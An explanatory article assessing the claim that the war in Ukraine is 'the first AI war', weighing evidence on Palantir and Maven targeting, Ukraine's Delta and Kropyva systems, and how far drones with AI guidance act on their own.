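# The claim that Russia's war in Ukraine is "the first AI war"

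## The phrase, its users and its critics

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the two countries were still at war in late 2026. Some journalists and commentators call the conflict "the first AI war" because, they argue, artificial intelligence (AI) has played a larger part in it than in any earlier war. The best-known use of the phrase is a cover that the American magazine *Time* ran in February 2024. Other analysts accept that both armies use AI but think the evidence does not yet justify the name.

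The claim depends a good deal on what counts as AI. The relevant definition is fairly narrow and covers software that learned its task from data, for instance by training on thousands of pictures of tanks until it could recognise a tank in a new one. It excludes digital maps, databases and ballistic calculators, even if an army depends on them, as well as drones that a pilot steers by radio throughout the flight.

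Armies use such software for decision support and for autonomy. In decision support, software finds, sorts or proposes targets, and people decide what to do about them. With autonomy, a weapon carries out some or all steps of a mission without a person controlling it. A partly autonomous drone may hold its own course, or keep following a vehicle its pilot has picked out, while the pilot still chooses what to hit. A weapon is fully autonomous only if it finds, selects and attacks a target with no human decision about that target. This is roughly what people mean by "killer robots", which Scientific American's *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation* defines as weapons that search for a class of targets, then select and attack one with little human control.

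### From proving ground to magazine cover

Speculation about AI began within a week of the invasion. On 1 March 2022, Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune's *A.I. is on the front lines of the war in Ukraine* that the war was shaping up to be a "key proving ground" for the technology. But he cautioned that autonomous weapons were "still in their infancy". His main Ukrainian example, the Turkish-made TB2 drone, could take off, cruise and land by itself, but a human operator decided when it dropped its bombs. VentureBeat's *The Russia-Ukraine conflict is a test case for AI in warfare* also presented the war as a test of AI.

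Later in March, WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) and WNYC's *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a radio discussion with WIRED's Will Knight, spread the more alarming idea that a Russian drone could identify targets using AI. The drone was the KUB-BLA, a loitering munition, or flying bomb that circles an area before diving at a target. Kahn's *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (2022) described one lying unexploded on a Kyiv street.

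The evidence for AI targeting was poor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* that neither WIRED nor anyone else had shown that the KUB-BLA drone had it. The manufacturer, Kalashnikov, had boasted about the drone's use in Ukraine and was unlikely to have kept quiet about such a feature. The Conversation's *Drones over Ukraine* likewise found that the feared Russian killer robots had not appeared. So the most dramatic version of the claim, that machines in Ukraine had begun choosing whom to kill, lost its main evidence early. By the time of *Time*'s cover, the argument rested mostly on software that analyses data for commanders.

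The war attracted many similar labels. The New Yorker called it "the first TikTok War" in March 2022, and the Washington Post called it the "first full-scale drone war" that December. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, adds "first commercial space war" and "first full-scale cyber war", but objects that a war with trenches, tank battles and nearly static front lines does not fit such simple generalisations.

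*Time* published the story online on 8 February 2024 and in print in its 26 February issue. The online title is *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024), which is a more modest claim than "the first AI war". The printed article is headlined "Battle-Tested", according to the issue's contents list (TIME, 2024). The magazine sells a print of the cover as "The First AI War", and the phrase "first AI war" appears in the online article only in a link to buy that print.

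In *Time*, the claim that Ukraine is the first AI war comes from the cover, and Bergengruen's article is much more cautious. She writes that the next generation of AI warfare "remains in its early stages", that the war had by all accounts settled into a stalemate, and that both sides were fighting with 20th-century weapons such as artillery and tanks. She cites sceptics who think AI tools have little effect on a war of attrition. She also quotes Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, who told a conference in November 2023, "The tech bros aren't helping us too much."

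### The case for the claim, and who was making it

Mykhailo Fedorov did much to make foreigners associate the war with AI. A former digital-marketing entrepreneur, he took charge of Ukraine's digital ministry in 2019, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. While in that post, he told Bergengruen, "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab." He became defence minister in January 2026. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he told the New York Times in an interview that Kramer reported in *Enter the killer robots* in May 2026. He said countries that had them would be safe, and he expected robots eventually to do all of the fighting.

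Both statements are about the future. The first sets a goal for an industry, and the nuclear comparison is a forecast about weapons that Ukraine mostly did not yet have. Kramer himself describes AI in Ukraine's weapons as "still in its infancy" and most useful for recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest.

Fedorov also had an openly commercial motive, because Ukraine needed weapons and money immediately and an industry for after the war. He and his deputies marketed the battlefield abroad as a laboratory, widened tax breaks for defence companies and toured conferences from San Francisco to Dubai. They set up Brave1, a government platform where companies and ordinary citizens could pitch military technology, and it had drawn more than 1,145 submissions by early 2024. His deputy Alex Bornyakov told Bergengruen that "the best way to help Ukraine is to invest in Ukraine." Eric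 Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and other investors put more than $10 million into D3, a Kyiv programme for military start-ups, and the Turkish drone maker Baykar committed nearly $100 million to a research and manufacturing centre.

By 2026 Fedorov's ministry was also letting companies from allied countries train AI models on sets of battlefield data, on condition that Ukraine received the resulting models. About 20 companies had expressed interest, according to Kramer, and the wider collection included more than 5 million annotated videos.

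Fedorov also had opponents at home. Kramer reports that some commanders thought talk of a rapid move to unmanned battle ignored the reality of the trenches, and that some analysts saw a power struggle between the minister and the generals. Fedorov had been in office for six months when President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in mid-July 2026. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* that Zelensky gave no public explanation and that many Ukrainians credited Fedorov with recent victories.

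The strongest statement about AI in use came from Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. In June 2022 Karp met Zelensky in Kyiv, the first leader of a major Western company to do so after the invasion. He told Bergengruen that Palantir's software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The software combines satellite images, drone footage, radar, thermal images and reports from people on the ground, and AI models then offer officers a choice of enemy positions to strike. The officers make the decision, so this is decision support. Bergengruen's article gives no evidence for "most" other than Karp's statement.

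Palantir supplied all this to Ukraine free of charge, though partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars towards the cost. The work helped the company's reputation. It had long been known as a secretive contractor for spies and immigration police, and in Ukraine it could show its products at work in a cause with wide support in the West. Early in January 2024, a month before the cover story, Israel's defence ministry signed an agreement to use Palantir's technology in the war against Hamas. Palantir also says its models improve with each strike, which gave it a technical reason to be in Ukraine. The Insider describes the country as in effect Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI.

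General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the third source in Bergengruen's article and the only one without an evident product to sell. In 2023 he told reporters about "the most significant fundamental change in the character of war" in recorded history. "Character of war" is a military term for how armies fight, as opposed to why. The words Bergengruen quotes don't mention Ukraine or AI. She makes the connection herself, writing that the experiments in Ukraine were accelerating the change Milley described. A general who says that war is changing is usually also arguing that his own forces should change with it, which gives him some interest in the claim, though a much weaker one than Karp's.

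Neither Fedorov nor Karp seems to have coined the phrase. Neither man uses the words "first AI war" in Bergengruen's article, and no instance of Fedorov using them elsewhere has been found. In 2024, he spoke of a "technology war" that had turned into a war of drones, and said AI targeting was at the testing stage, according to Ukrinform's *Prototypes of AI drones may appear on battlefield before year-end*. Two years later, when he announced a new military AI centre, he was still using the term "technological war", according to UNN's *Drones, Middle Strike, Deep Strike and beyond*. It is less certain that Karp has never used the phrase. His statements here do not contain it, but he talks to the press often and may have used it elsewhere.

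Fedorov and Karp had something to gain, but that does not make their statements false, and they knew more than most outsiders about what the software did. Still, their accounts need checking against those of people with less at stake.

### The case against

Robin Fontes, a retired US Army major general and former deputy commander at Army Cyber Command, and Jorrit Kamminga, a researcher on military AI, raised the basic objection in early 2023, a year before *Time*'s cover. "A drone war, however, is not immediately an AI war," they wrote in *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare*. A drone may carry no AI, so counting drones measures how far an army has moved to remote control but not how much of that shift involves learned software.

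Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* is an example of the slide they warned against. It calls the conflict "possibly the first truly AI war" because both sides have come to rely on small drones for scouting and bombing, but drones can do both without AI.

OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense* reproduces long extracts from Fontes and Kamminga, who find AI most widely used to analyse satellite images and other location data, and also used for facial recognition and for processing intercepted Russian radio traffic. They call the war an unprecedented testing ground, but answer "Not yet" to the question of whether it signals a change in the character of war. This directly contradicts the use *Time* made of Milley. They end by saying that AI systems are learning from Ukraine to fight "the next one: the AI war".

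Fontes and Kamminga compare Ukraine with visions of a fully networked battlefield, some of them with hardly any human decisions, and few wars could meet that standard. A defender of the phrase might reply that AI can matter a great deal by sorting images in a back office, even if nothing at the front looks futuristic. Fontes and Kamminga partly concede this, since they expect most military AI to be used far from the battlefield, in planning, logistics and maintenance.

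In early 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that when she raised the subject with soldiers, they said, "Come on, we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars." She said they were glad that people abroad thought Ukraine was so advanced, but the reality was different. Bondar was recalling conversations and gave no names or numbers. Her account still carries some weight, because Ukrainians had good reason not to correct a flattering impression.

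Bondar also gave evidence for Fontes and Kamminga's distinction. The military told her that it carried out about 80% of its strikes with drones but was nowhere near fighting an AI war. It had partial autonomy, such as drones that could navigate or recognise objects by themselves. Commanders kept a person in charge of the strike because the software made too many mistakes. In one case it classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake convinced those who saw it that they could not leave the decision to a machine. Bondar said the motive was safety more than ethics, and that Ukraine had no law limiting military AI.

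Her November 2024 report for CSIS, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, takes a similar view, describing AI as in "experimental deployment" and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. However, her CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI had replaced 99 percent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, which makes the claim harder to dismiss outright. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, was still arguing in June 2025 that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not arrived.

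Ukrainian officials have since made bolder claims. In June 2026 the defence ministry's AI chief told Reuters that AI would form "a new paradigm of warfare" and was "already actively doing so", according to KiprInform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage*. But he said the decisive stage, a contest between rival AI networks that oversee the whole battlefield, was three to five years away.

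### Four readings of the phrase

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "the first AI war" to make at least four different claims, which need different evidence.

- The first war in which an army used AI at all. This is the easiest reading to attack, since Georgetown Security Studies Review already calls Israel's 2021 operation in Gaza that country's "first AI war". The Human Security Centre reports a narrower version, that Ukraine is the first international conflict in which both sides have deployed AI for military purposes.
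- The first war in which AI was central. UNITED24 Media's *AI Arms Race*, from a Ukrainian outlet, states this outright: AI is "no longer just a support tool" but is "central to battlefield operations". Karp's remark about targeting would support it if true. To establish it, one would have to show that the fighting would have gone differently without AI.
- The first war in which weapons chose their own targets. This was the fear of March 2022, and it is what Bondar's soldiers had in mind when they spoke of killer robots. It requires full autonomy in actual combat; a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot picked does not qualify.
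- The first large testing ground for military AI. Fedorov, Bergengruen, Fontes and Kamminga all describe Ukraine in some such terms, and in July 2025 the government made it a formal offer. Its "Test in Ukraine" scheme, according to Autonomy Global's *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons*, invites foreign manufacturers to try out their weapons in combat and sends them performance data from the front. A war can be a very good place to test AI without AI having much effect on who wins it.

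## How much of Ukraine's targeting relies on AI

Alex Karp credited Palantir with "most of the targeting in Ukraine" a year before *Time*'s cover. Reuters reported the remark in February 2023, and a Palantir spokesperson explained that the software helped Ukraine hit targets such as tanks and artillery (Dastin, 2023). Neither Karp nor the spokesperson gave a number.

Karp's remark that the software was "responsible" for the targeting is ambiguous. It could mean that the software found targets nobody had noticed, that it combined sightings soldiers had already reported, or only that an officer had it open when choosing what to hit. Much of what Palantir sells, such as software that stores reports and shows them on one map, also isn't AI. So even if Karp is right about Palantir, Ukraine's targeting could depend fairly little on AI.

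### One target, from sighting to strike

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an attack that officers ran from an underground command post on the eastern front. Software put coloured frames around what it recognised in live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange for doubtful cases. Then a frame around a Russian soldier running along a tree line turned red. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into Delta, Ukraine's military software for sharing battlefield information, and a marker appeared on a map that all units in the area could see. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attempt to drone teams from two other units.

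| Step | What happened | What did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | A drone filmed the tree line. Other targets come from satellites, radio intercepts or informants. | People and sensors |
| Merging of data | Delta brought the video together with other intelligence. | Ordinary software |
| Recognition | A red frame appeared around the soldier. | AI |
| Proposal | The frame drew the officers' attention to him. | AI, with people watching |
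| Decision | The officers chose to attack. | People |
| Order | The marker reached nearby units, and drone teams launched. | People, using ordinary software |
| Damage check | The officer passed on video of the miss. | People, using ordinary software |

AI's role in this attack was to detect the soldier and point him out. Many Ukrainian units have had people do this by watching the video, although people get tired and miss things. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the journalist David Kirichenko describes operators who watch live feeds from small Mavic drones and mark Russian positions on the map themselves.

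The attack was also quick, and much of that speed came from ordinary software. One battalion chief of staff estimated to Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five. They attribute the gain to Delta, which joins reconnaissance and strike tools in one system. That would save time even if people did all the spotting.

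### Palantir's satellite maps

Much of the early publicity was about Palantir's MetaConstellation. A user asks about a place, and the software finds which commercial satellites have pictures of it or will soon pass overhead. This search doesn't use AI, but the software can then run AI models on the pictures to identify objects such as vehicles.

The Washington Post's *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine* describes two Ukrainian officers using Palantir's software on a laptop to view detailed maps of the battlefield at Bakhmut, overlaid with targeting intelligence that came mostly from commercial satellites. The columnist saw this with the approval of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, so it was a demonstration by the seller. It is decent evidence that Ukrainian officers used the software in a major battle, but it doesn't show how many targets came from the software.

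Satellites pass over at intervals, so their pictures are good for finding depots, headquarters and dug-in guns, but much less useful for finding a soldier running along a tree line. Drones find most targets of that sort, and their crews report them to Delta.

Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas, told CEPA that Palantir had great visualisation tools but that Delta was better at collecting data. She said the Ukrainians used Palantir mostly at command centres with strong internet connections. The newsletter Events in Ukraine similarly concluded in May 2026 that Palantir was used for higher-level planning and Delta by combat units.

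UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview from May 2026, recalls Karp's old claim and notes that he had become more cautious. "Parts of that system are us," he said of Ukraine's targeting, "but a large part was built by them." Events in Ukraine quotes him going further with a German audience, telling them that Ukrainians write "almost all the code" for targeting and air defence. He had a reason to say so, because he was reassuring possible customers that they would keep control of their data. Ukraine's own systems had also grown a lot since 2023, so his later statements don't prove his original claim false, but they do make it a poor description of the war in 2026.

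### Maven and the Americans in Wiesbaden

Ukraine also received targets from an American base in Wiesbaden, Germany. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), an account of this work for the US Army War College, relies heavily on Adam Entous's March 2025 investigation in the New York Times. Early in 2022, the US Army sent more than 300 people from the headquarters of its XVIII Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden. Together with officers from allied countries, they analysed intelligence, prioritised targets and sent Ukraine the coordinates of Russian forces.

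The Americans called these "points of interest", because "targets" would have suggested that the United States was itself fighting Russia. The Pentagon maintained that Ukraine made the battlefield decisions. The Americans were more directly involved in strikes with HIMARS, the precise rocket launchers they supplied. They reviewed Ukrainian target lists, advised on where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. Jones writes that from November 2022 Ukrainian commanders had enough intelligence of their own to act more independently.

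Some of these points came from Maven, the US military's programme for AI analysis of intelligence. It began in 2017 with software that looked for objects in drone video, and Palantir later built its main platform, the Maven Smart System. Karp's "most" may therefore include targets that American soldiers found in Germany. That would make his claim more plausible, but less about Ukraine's own army.

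*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, cites the book's figures that the corps, with Maven's help, sent Ukraine 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. A person had to approve what the software found, but the review may have been brief. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

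Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, say that Maven's models were not ready for snow, tanks or Ukraine in general when the invasion began. The Americans collected more satellite images, called technology companies and had the models retrained overnight, using the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv as training data. Manson says that the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds on a target the Americans had found, though this was evidently the best case.

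Two years later, Maven was still worse than people at recognising tanks. York (2024), citing Bloomberg's figures in the Kyiv Independent, reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. The soldiers were analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, the same formation that supported Ukraine. A less accurate program can still be useful if it searches far more images than analysts could and they check what it finds. But that check is essential when the program gets about four tanks in ten wrong. The New York Times, which York also cites, called Maven's results in Ukraine mixed.

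### How much of Delta is AI

Ukraine's own system, Delta, is a better guide to everyday targeting. According to CSIS, volunteers from Aerorozvidka built it as a digital map, the defence ministry took it over in 2023, and its developers began adding AI in 2024. Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield map, therefore had no AI in February 2023, when Dastin reported Karp's claim.

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (the acronym stands for the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces in one network) describes the parts of Delta as they stood in late 2024. Three of its figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share:

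- Military personnel added information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to the map.
- With Vezha, a system for watching and discussing live drone video, Ukrainian forces identified and classified over 4,000 objects a day, or about 120,000 a month. Vezha lets people mark what they see, so this is largely human work.
- Avengers, the AI software that recognises equipment in video from drones and fixed cameras, detected about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or some 52,000 a month.

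On these numbers, Avengers' detections came to less than a tenth of what people reported, but the comparison is crude. Avengers looked only for equipment, while people also reported troops and positions, so its share of the equipment found may have been much higher. However, it may also have counted the same tank each time a drone flew past, and a detection does not necessarily lead to an attack. Even with generous allowances, it is hard to conclude from these figures that Ukraine's army found most of its targets with AI in 2024.

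The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, from a 2025 conference in London, reports that the Avengers software can identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and takes 2.2 seconds to identify a single item. It doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters just as much because a program could find every vehicle by also flagging many things that aren't vehicles.

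By October 2025 the number meant something slightly different. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) quotes Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, as saying that the AI detected individual pieces of equipment with "70% accuracy". He added that night detection was still in development, whereas Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, was already advertising that Avengers could find camouflaged vehicles in low light, fog and snow. All these figures come from the government that owns the software and was showing it to foreign partners. They also can't be compared with Maven's 60 percent, because that figure is for tanks in several kinds of imagery, while Avengers' is for all sorts of equipment in video.

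### The program that sped up the artillery

The best reason to doubt that AI explains Ukraine's fast targeting is Kropyva, a program developed in 2014 by the volunteer organisation Army SOS. A soldier enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet or phone, and the program calculates the aiming data and sends it with the coordinates to the nearest available battery. The calculation uses geometry and ballistics and doesn't require a model trained on images of tanks.

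CSIS reported in November 2024 that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units had adopted Kropyva as their main fire-control system. Kropyva routinely cut the time between receiving an order and hitting the target by up to a factor of ten. Volunteers produced 11 new battlefield systems of this general type between 2014 and 2022. According to CSIS, these systems used modern data and software techniques but no machine learning.

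Kropyva does not refute Karp by itself, because it starts work only when someone has coordinates to enter, and those could have come from Palantir. It does undermine the argument from speed. People often cite reports of targeting in minutes as evidence of AI, but Ukraine's gunners had got much of that speed from a calculator and a network. This fits the report's overall judgement that AI mostly played a supporting role by helping people to see more, while other software helped them to shoot faster.

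### What had changed by 2026

That judgement is now two years old, and the system has since come to use more AI. RealClearDefense (2026) notes that Delta gained automatic, real-time detection of enemy equipment in August 2025, the month the ministry ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces. A year later, Méheut and Konovalova saw the coloured frames in an ordinary regimental command post, where the software picked out a man on foot, who is harder to detect than a tank. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, from October 2026, reports that unmanned systems at the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month. Nobody can watch all of that closely. For accuracy, the article still uses the ministry's 70 percent figure from 2025, so there is no published measure of how much the software has improved.

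Palantir's work had also changed. Levytska reports in *Ukraine integrating AI into warfare together with American company Palantir* that, after meeting Karp in May 2026, Fedorov listed what the partnership had produced. He named a system for analysing Russian air attacks in detail, AI for processing large volumes of intelligence, and technology for planning deep strikes (attacks far behind the front). These jobs are significant, but they are quite different from picking out tanks and guns. A refinery stays where it is, so the planners of a deep strike presumably need more help getting a drone past the air defences than finding the target.

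In January 2026 Ukraine also opened the Brave1 Dataroom, again with Palantir, as a secure platform where developers train AI models on real battlefield data. Fedorov said in May that over 100 companies were training more than 80 models there, all to detect and intercept aerial targets. The models are meant to stop Russian drones, and these figures don't show how many are in use. According to UNITED24 Media's interview with Karp, officials aim to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95 percent. The Dataroom is strong support for calling Ukraine a testing ground, but it provides little evidence about who or what chooses ground targets.

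The ministry has set up a Defence AI Centre, known as A1, under Danylo Tsvok, the AI chief who spoke to Reuters in June. His team's newest product in August was SPECTR, a chatbot that links to Delta and answers commanders' questions. Commanders were soon to try it for planning attacks, which would bring AI closer to the decision than the frames on a video do. "The side that can make decisions faster will have the advantage in the war," Tsvok told Méheut and Konovalova. His forecast is reasonable, but it also supports the case for funding his centre.

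### Whether anyone can check "most"

Confirming Karp's claim would require a count of the targets Ukraine attacked in some period and a record of how it found each one. Only part of the count is public. Shmyhal said that Delta had verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months of 2025, or roughly 2,100 a day, and that a quarter of them were personnel. He did not say how many were found using Palantir, using Avengers or by a soldier watching a screen.

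If daily totals in 2022 were similar, Maven's record of 267 points would have been a small part of them. The figures come from different years, though, and a point of interest for a HIMARS launcher could be a headquarters or an ammunition depot, worth far more than a single vehicle. Karp's claim is therefore more believable for the value of the targets than for their number. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Defence Minister Claims "$15 Billion" Success* (2024) reports that Rustem Umerov, the minister at the time, made a similar claim for Delta, saying it had helped to destroy Russian equipment worth more than $15 billion. Delta and Palantir may both have helped to destroy some of the same equipment.

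The American records are not available to the public. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from US freedom of information requests for years. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Maven Smart System came about, omits details of the system's use because it is still operational.

Ukraine could answer much of this question from its own records. According to CSIS, every object on Delta's map includes information about its source, so that a soldier can contact whoever reported it, and the system never deletes data. The ministry could count how many objects came from AI and how many of those its forces went on to hit, but no such count is public.

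## How far drones in Ukraine act on their own

The AI in Delta and Maven runs on computers well behind the fighting, and people decide what to do with its results. Both armies also have drones with AI on board that can take over part of the pilot's job. It is harder to find out how many of these drones they have and whether any choose their own targets.

### From piloted drone to full autonomy

The most common weapon of this kind is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and steers it into the target by radio. An ordinary FPV drone has no AI. Developers have automated the pilot's work one function at a time, and CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukrainian firms were selling the automated functions as separate add-ons for many types of drone.

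Some drones can stay on course without satellite signals such as GPS. Their software may compare the camera's view with a stored map, which often involves image recognition trained by machine learning. Older methods, such as tracking the drone's movements, involve no AI. In either case, the software only brings the drone to the right area.

Final guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps going even if the radio link fails. *Ukranian Drones*, a web copy of what appears to be a New York Times report, describes one such attack in 2025. As a Bumblebee drone approached a building, a soldier called Lipa flicked a switch to give up control of it. The drone lost its signal on the way down but hit the outside wall, after drones flown by hand had missed. It was unclear whether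 the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

Target recognition software marks possible tanks or soldiers in the video, much like the coloured frames in the command post, and can help a pilot who does all the flying. With target selection, the software also chooses which of these objects the drone will attack, and the drone is fully autonomous if no person decides on the target.

A drone with final guidance and a fully autonomous drone can look identical in a video, because both fly the last seconds alone. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, describes drones on both sides that sometimes fly those seconds without a pilot. A person could still have chosen every target.

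### Jamming, and the cable that avoids it

Armies wanted this software mainly because of electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and satellite signals. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) quote a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", who compares a pilot's signal to a song. He says his unit can drown out the song with a bigger speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't follow the words. It can also imitate the pilot and send false commands.

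The effect of jamming depends on how the drone is programmed to respond. Some drones fly on, and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit has switched jamming on and off to keep drones of the second type circling until they ran out of fuel. A drone with final guidance is harder to stop this way because it no longer needs its pilot after locking on.

But armies found a simpler answer, the fibre-optic drone. It unrolls a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. The drone needs no AI, and the pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable limits how far it can fly.

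The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that both armies turned to drones guided by fibre-optic cable after running into trouble with machine vision. Russian developers worked on both technologies in parallel, probably to avoid waiting for the software to mature. From mid-2024 their fibre-optic drones were making precise strikes on armoured vehicles, and by spring 2025 Ukraine was rushing to catch up in production. Wire guidance, a decades-old idea, therefore met much of the demand that was expected to make AI indispensable.

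### The Lancet's missing box

In autumn 2023, several reports said that both armies had small drones that could home in on targets by themselves. The Russian example was a version of the Lancet, a loitering munition, and the Ukrainian one was the Saker Scout. In early 2024, Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* concluded that neither drone seemed to have made a measurable difference after more than four months of testing at the front.

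Videos from Lancet operators' screens had often shown a box around the target and the words "target locked". In mid-February 2024, the journalist David Hambling wrote that neither had appeared in any video from the previous two weeks or so. He inferred that Russia had released the targeting software too early and withdrawn it.

This is inferred from what was missing in videos posted online, and Russia could have kept the software and removed the display. Even when the box appeared, the video didn't show whether it was steering the drone or only helping the operator see. But three drone specialists found Hambling's explanation plausible, including two who are usually enthusiastic about the technology. The Institute for the Study of War also cites footage published in late January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

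Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was sceptical about the Saker Scout too. She also doubted that onboard AI would spread in this war even if it worked, because of its cost. She told Breaking Defense that both armies preferred to buy many cheap drones and count on some getting through.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

A year later, CSIS reported much better performance from the technology. In a March 2025 study, it said that autonomous navigation, which includes final guidance, raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. It also said that drones with autonomous navigation are "three to four times more likely" to succeed, and that one or two can often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

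These figures are not quite consistent. A rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent is an improvement of about three and a half to four times, but a rise from 10 percent is one of seven to eight times. Going from eight or nine drones per target to one or two is an improvement of four to nine times. "Three to four times" is therefore at the low end of the study's own range.

The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who had products to sell. Its standard for success also seems fairly loose. CSIS notes that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point of the target.

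GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* also gives the 80 percent figure, but as what new drones could achieve "if successful". Sources therefore give the figure as both a forecast and a result, without published trial data for either.

If these figures held across the front, a drone that hits four times as often would be worth up to four times the price, which would answer much of Pettyjohn's objection about cost. But according to CSIS, Ukrainian forces only began buying AI-enhanced drones in quantity in 2024. They bought 10,000 that year, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built. The low share could mean that purchasing had barely started, or that commanders had less faith in the drones than the makers did.

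### Why 95 percent of strikes is not a measure of AI

The two CSIS figures give an estimate of the share of Ukraine's drone hits that involved final guidance. If five of every 1,000 drones have final guidance and hit 80 percent of the time, they make four hits. If the other 995 hit 20 percent of the time, they make 199. Drones with final guidance would then make four of the 203 hits, or about 2 percent.

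If a share *s* of drones has final guidance and these hit *n* times as often as the rest, they account for *ns* / (*ns* + 1 − *s*) of all hits. This estimate assumes that both kinds of drone fly against similar targets and that the army uses them at the same rate.

Neither government appears to have published a newer share, so for 2026 the formula can only show how common drones with final guidance would have had to become. In the table, 0.5 percent is the share for 2024, and the other two shares are hypothetical.

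| Share of drones with final guidance | Share of all hits if they hit 4 times as often | Share of all hits if they hit 8 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% |

Even on the most generous reading of CSIS's hit rates, final guidance produced only a small part of the hits in 2024. But drones with final guidance would make half of all hits once they were a fifth of the fleet, or 400,000 drones at 2024 production levels.

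Fedorov has said that drones carry out 95 percent of Ukraine's strikes. That figure includes drones without AI, so Fontes and Kamminga's warning about counting drones applies. Based on the 2024 numbers, drones with final guidance would account for roughly 2 of those 95 percentage points.

War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports under the heading "The AI Arms Race in Ukraine" that drones cause roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties, a figure that includes drones without AI.

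An unmanned attack is not necessarily autonomous. In December 2024, Ukraine sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, without infantry, against Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated the robots by remote control.

### June 2025: not at scale

The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither army had used AI drones at scale. The institute defines AI more strictly than usual, and does not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person has to identify a target before the drone can follow it. The finding doesn't depend on that definition, because it also covers drones with simpler machine learning.

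Its evidence from Ukrainian manufacturers is less favourable than CSIS's. One manufacturer had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years when he called the technology "raw" in May 2025. He said that final guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but that quadcopters at the front struggled to get within range of a target and had trouble following moving ones. He also said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS had reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Both may be right about different drones, since cameras and targets vary, but a range measured on one model clearly doesn't hold for all.

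The head of another Ukrainian company said Russia had placed jammers along the front line as well as beside likely targets, so pilots could lose contact soon after launch. Better recognition would not solve this problem, because final guidance cannot help a pilot who loses the video feed before finding a target to lock on to.

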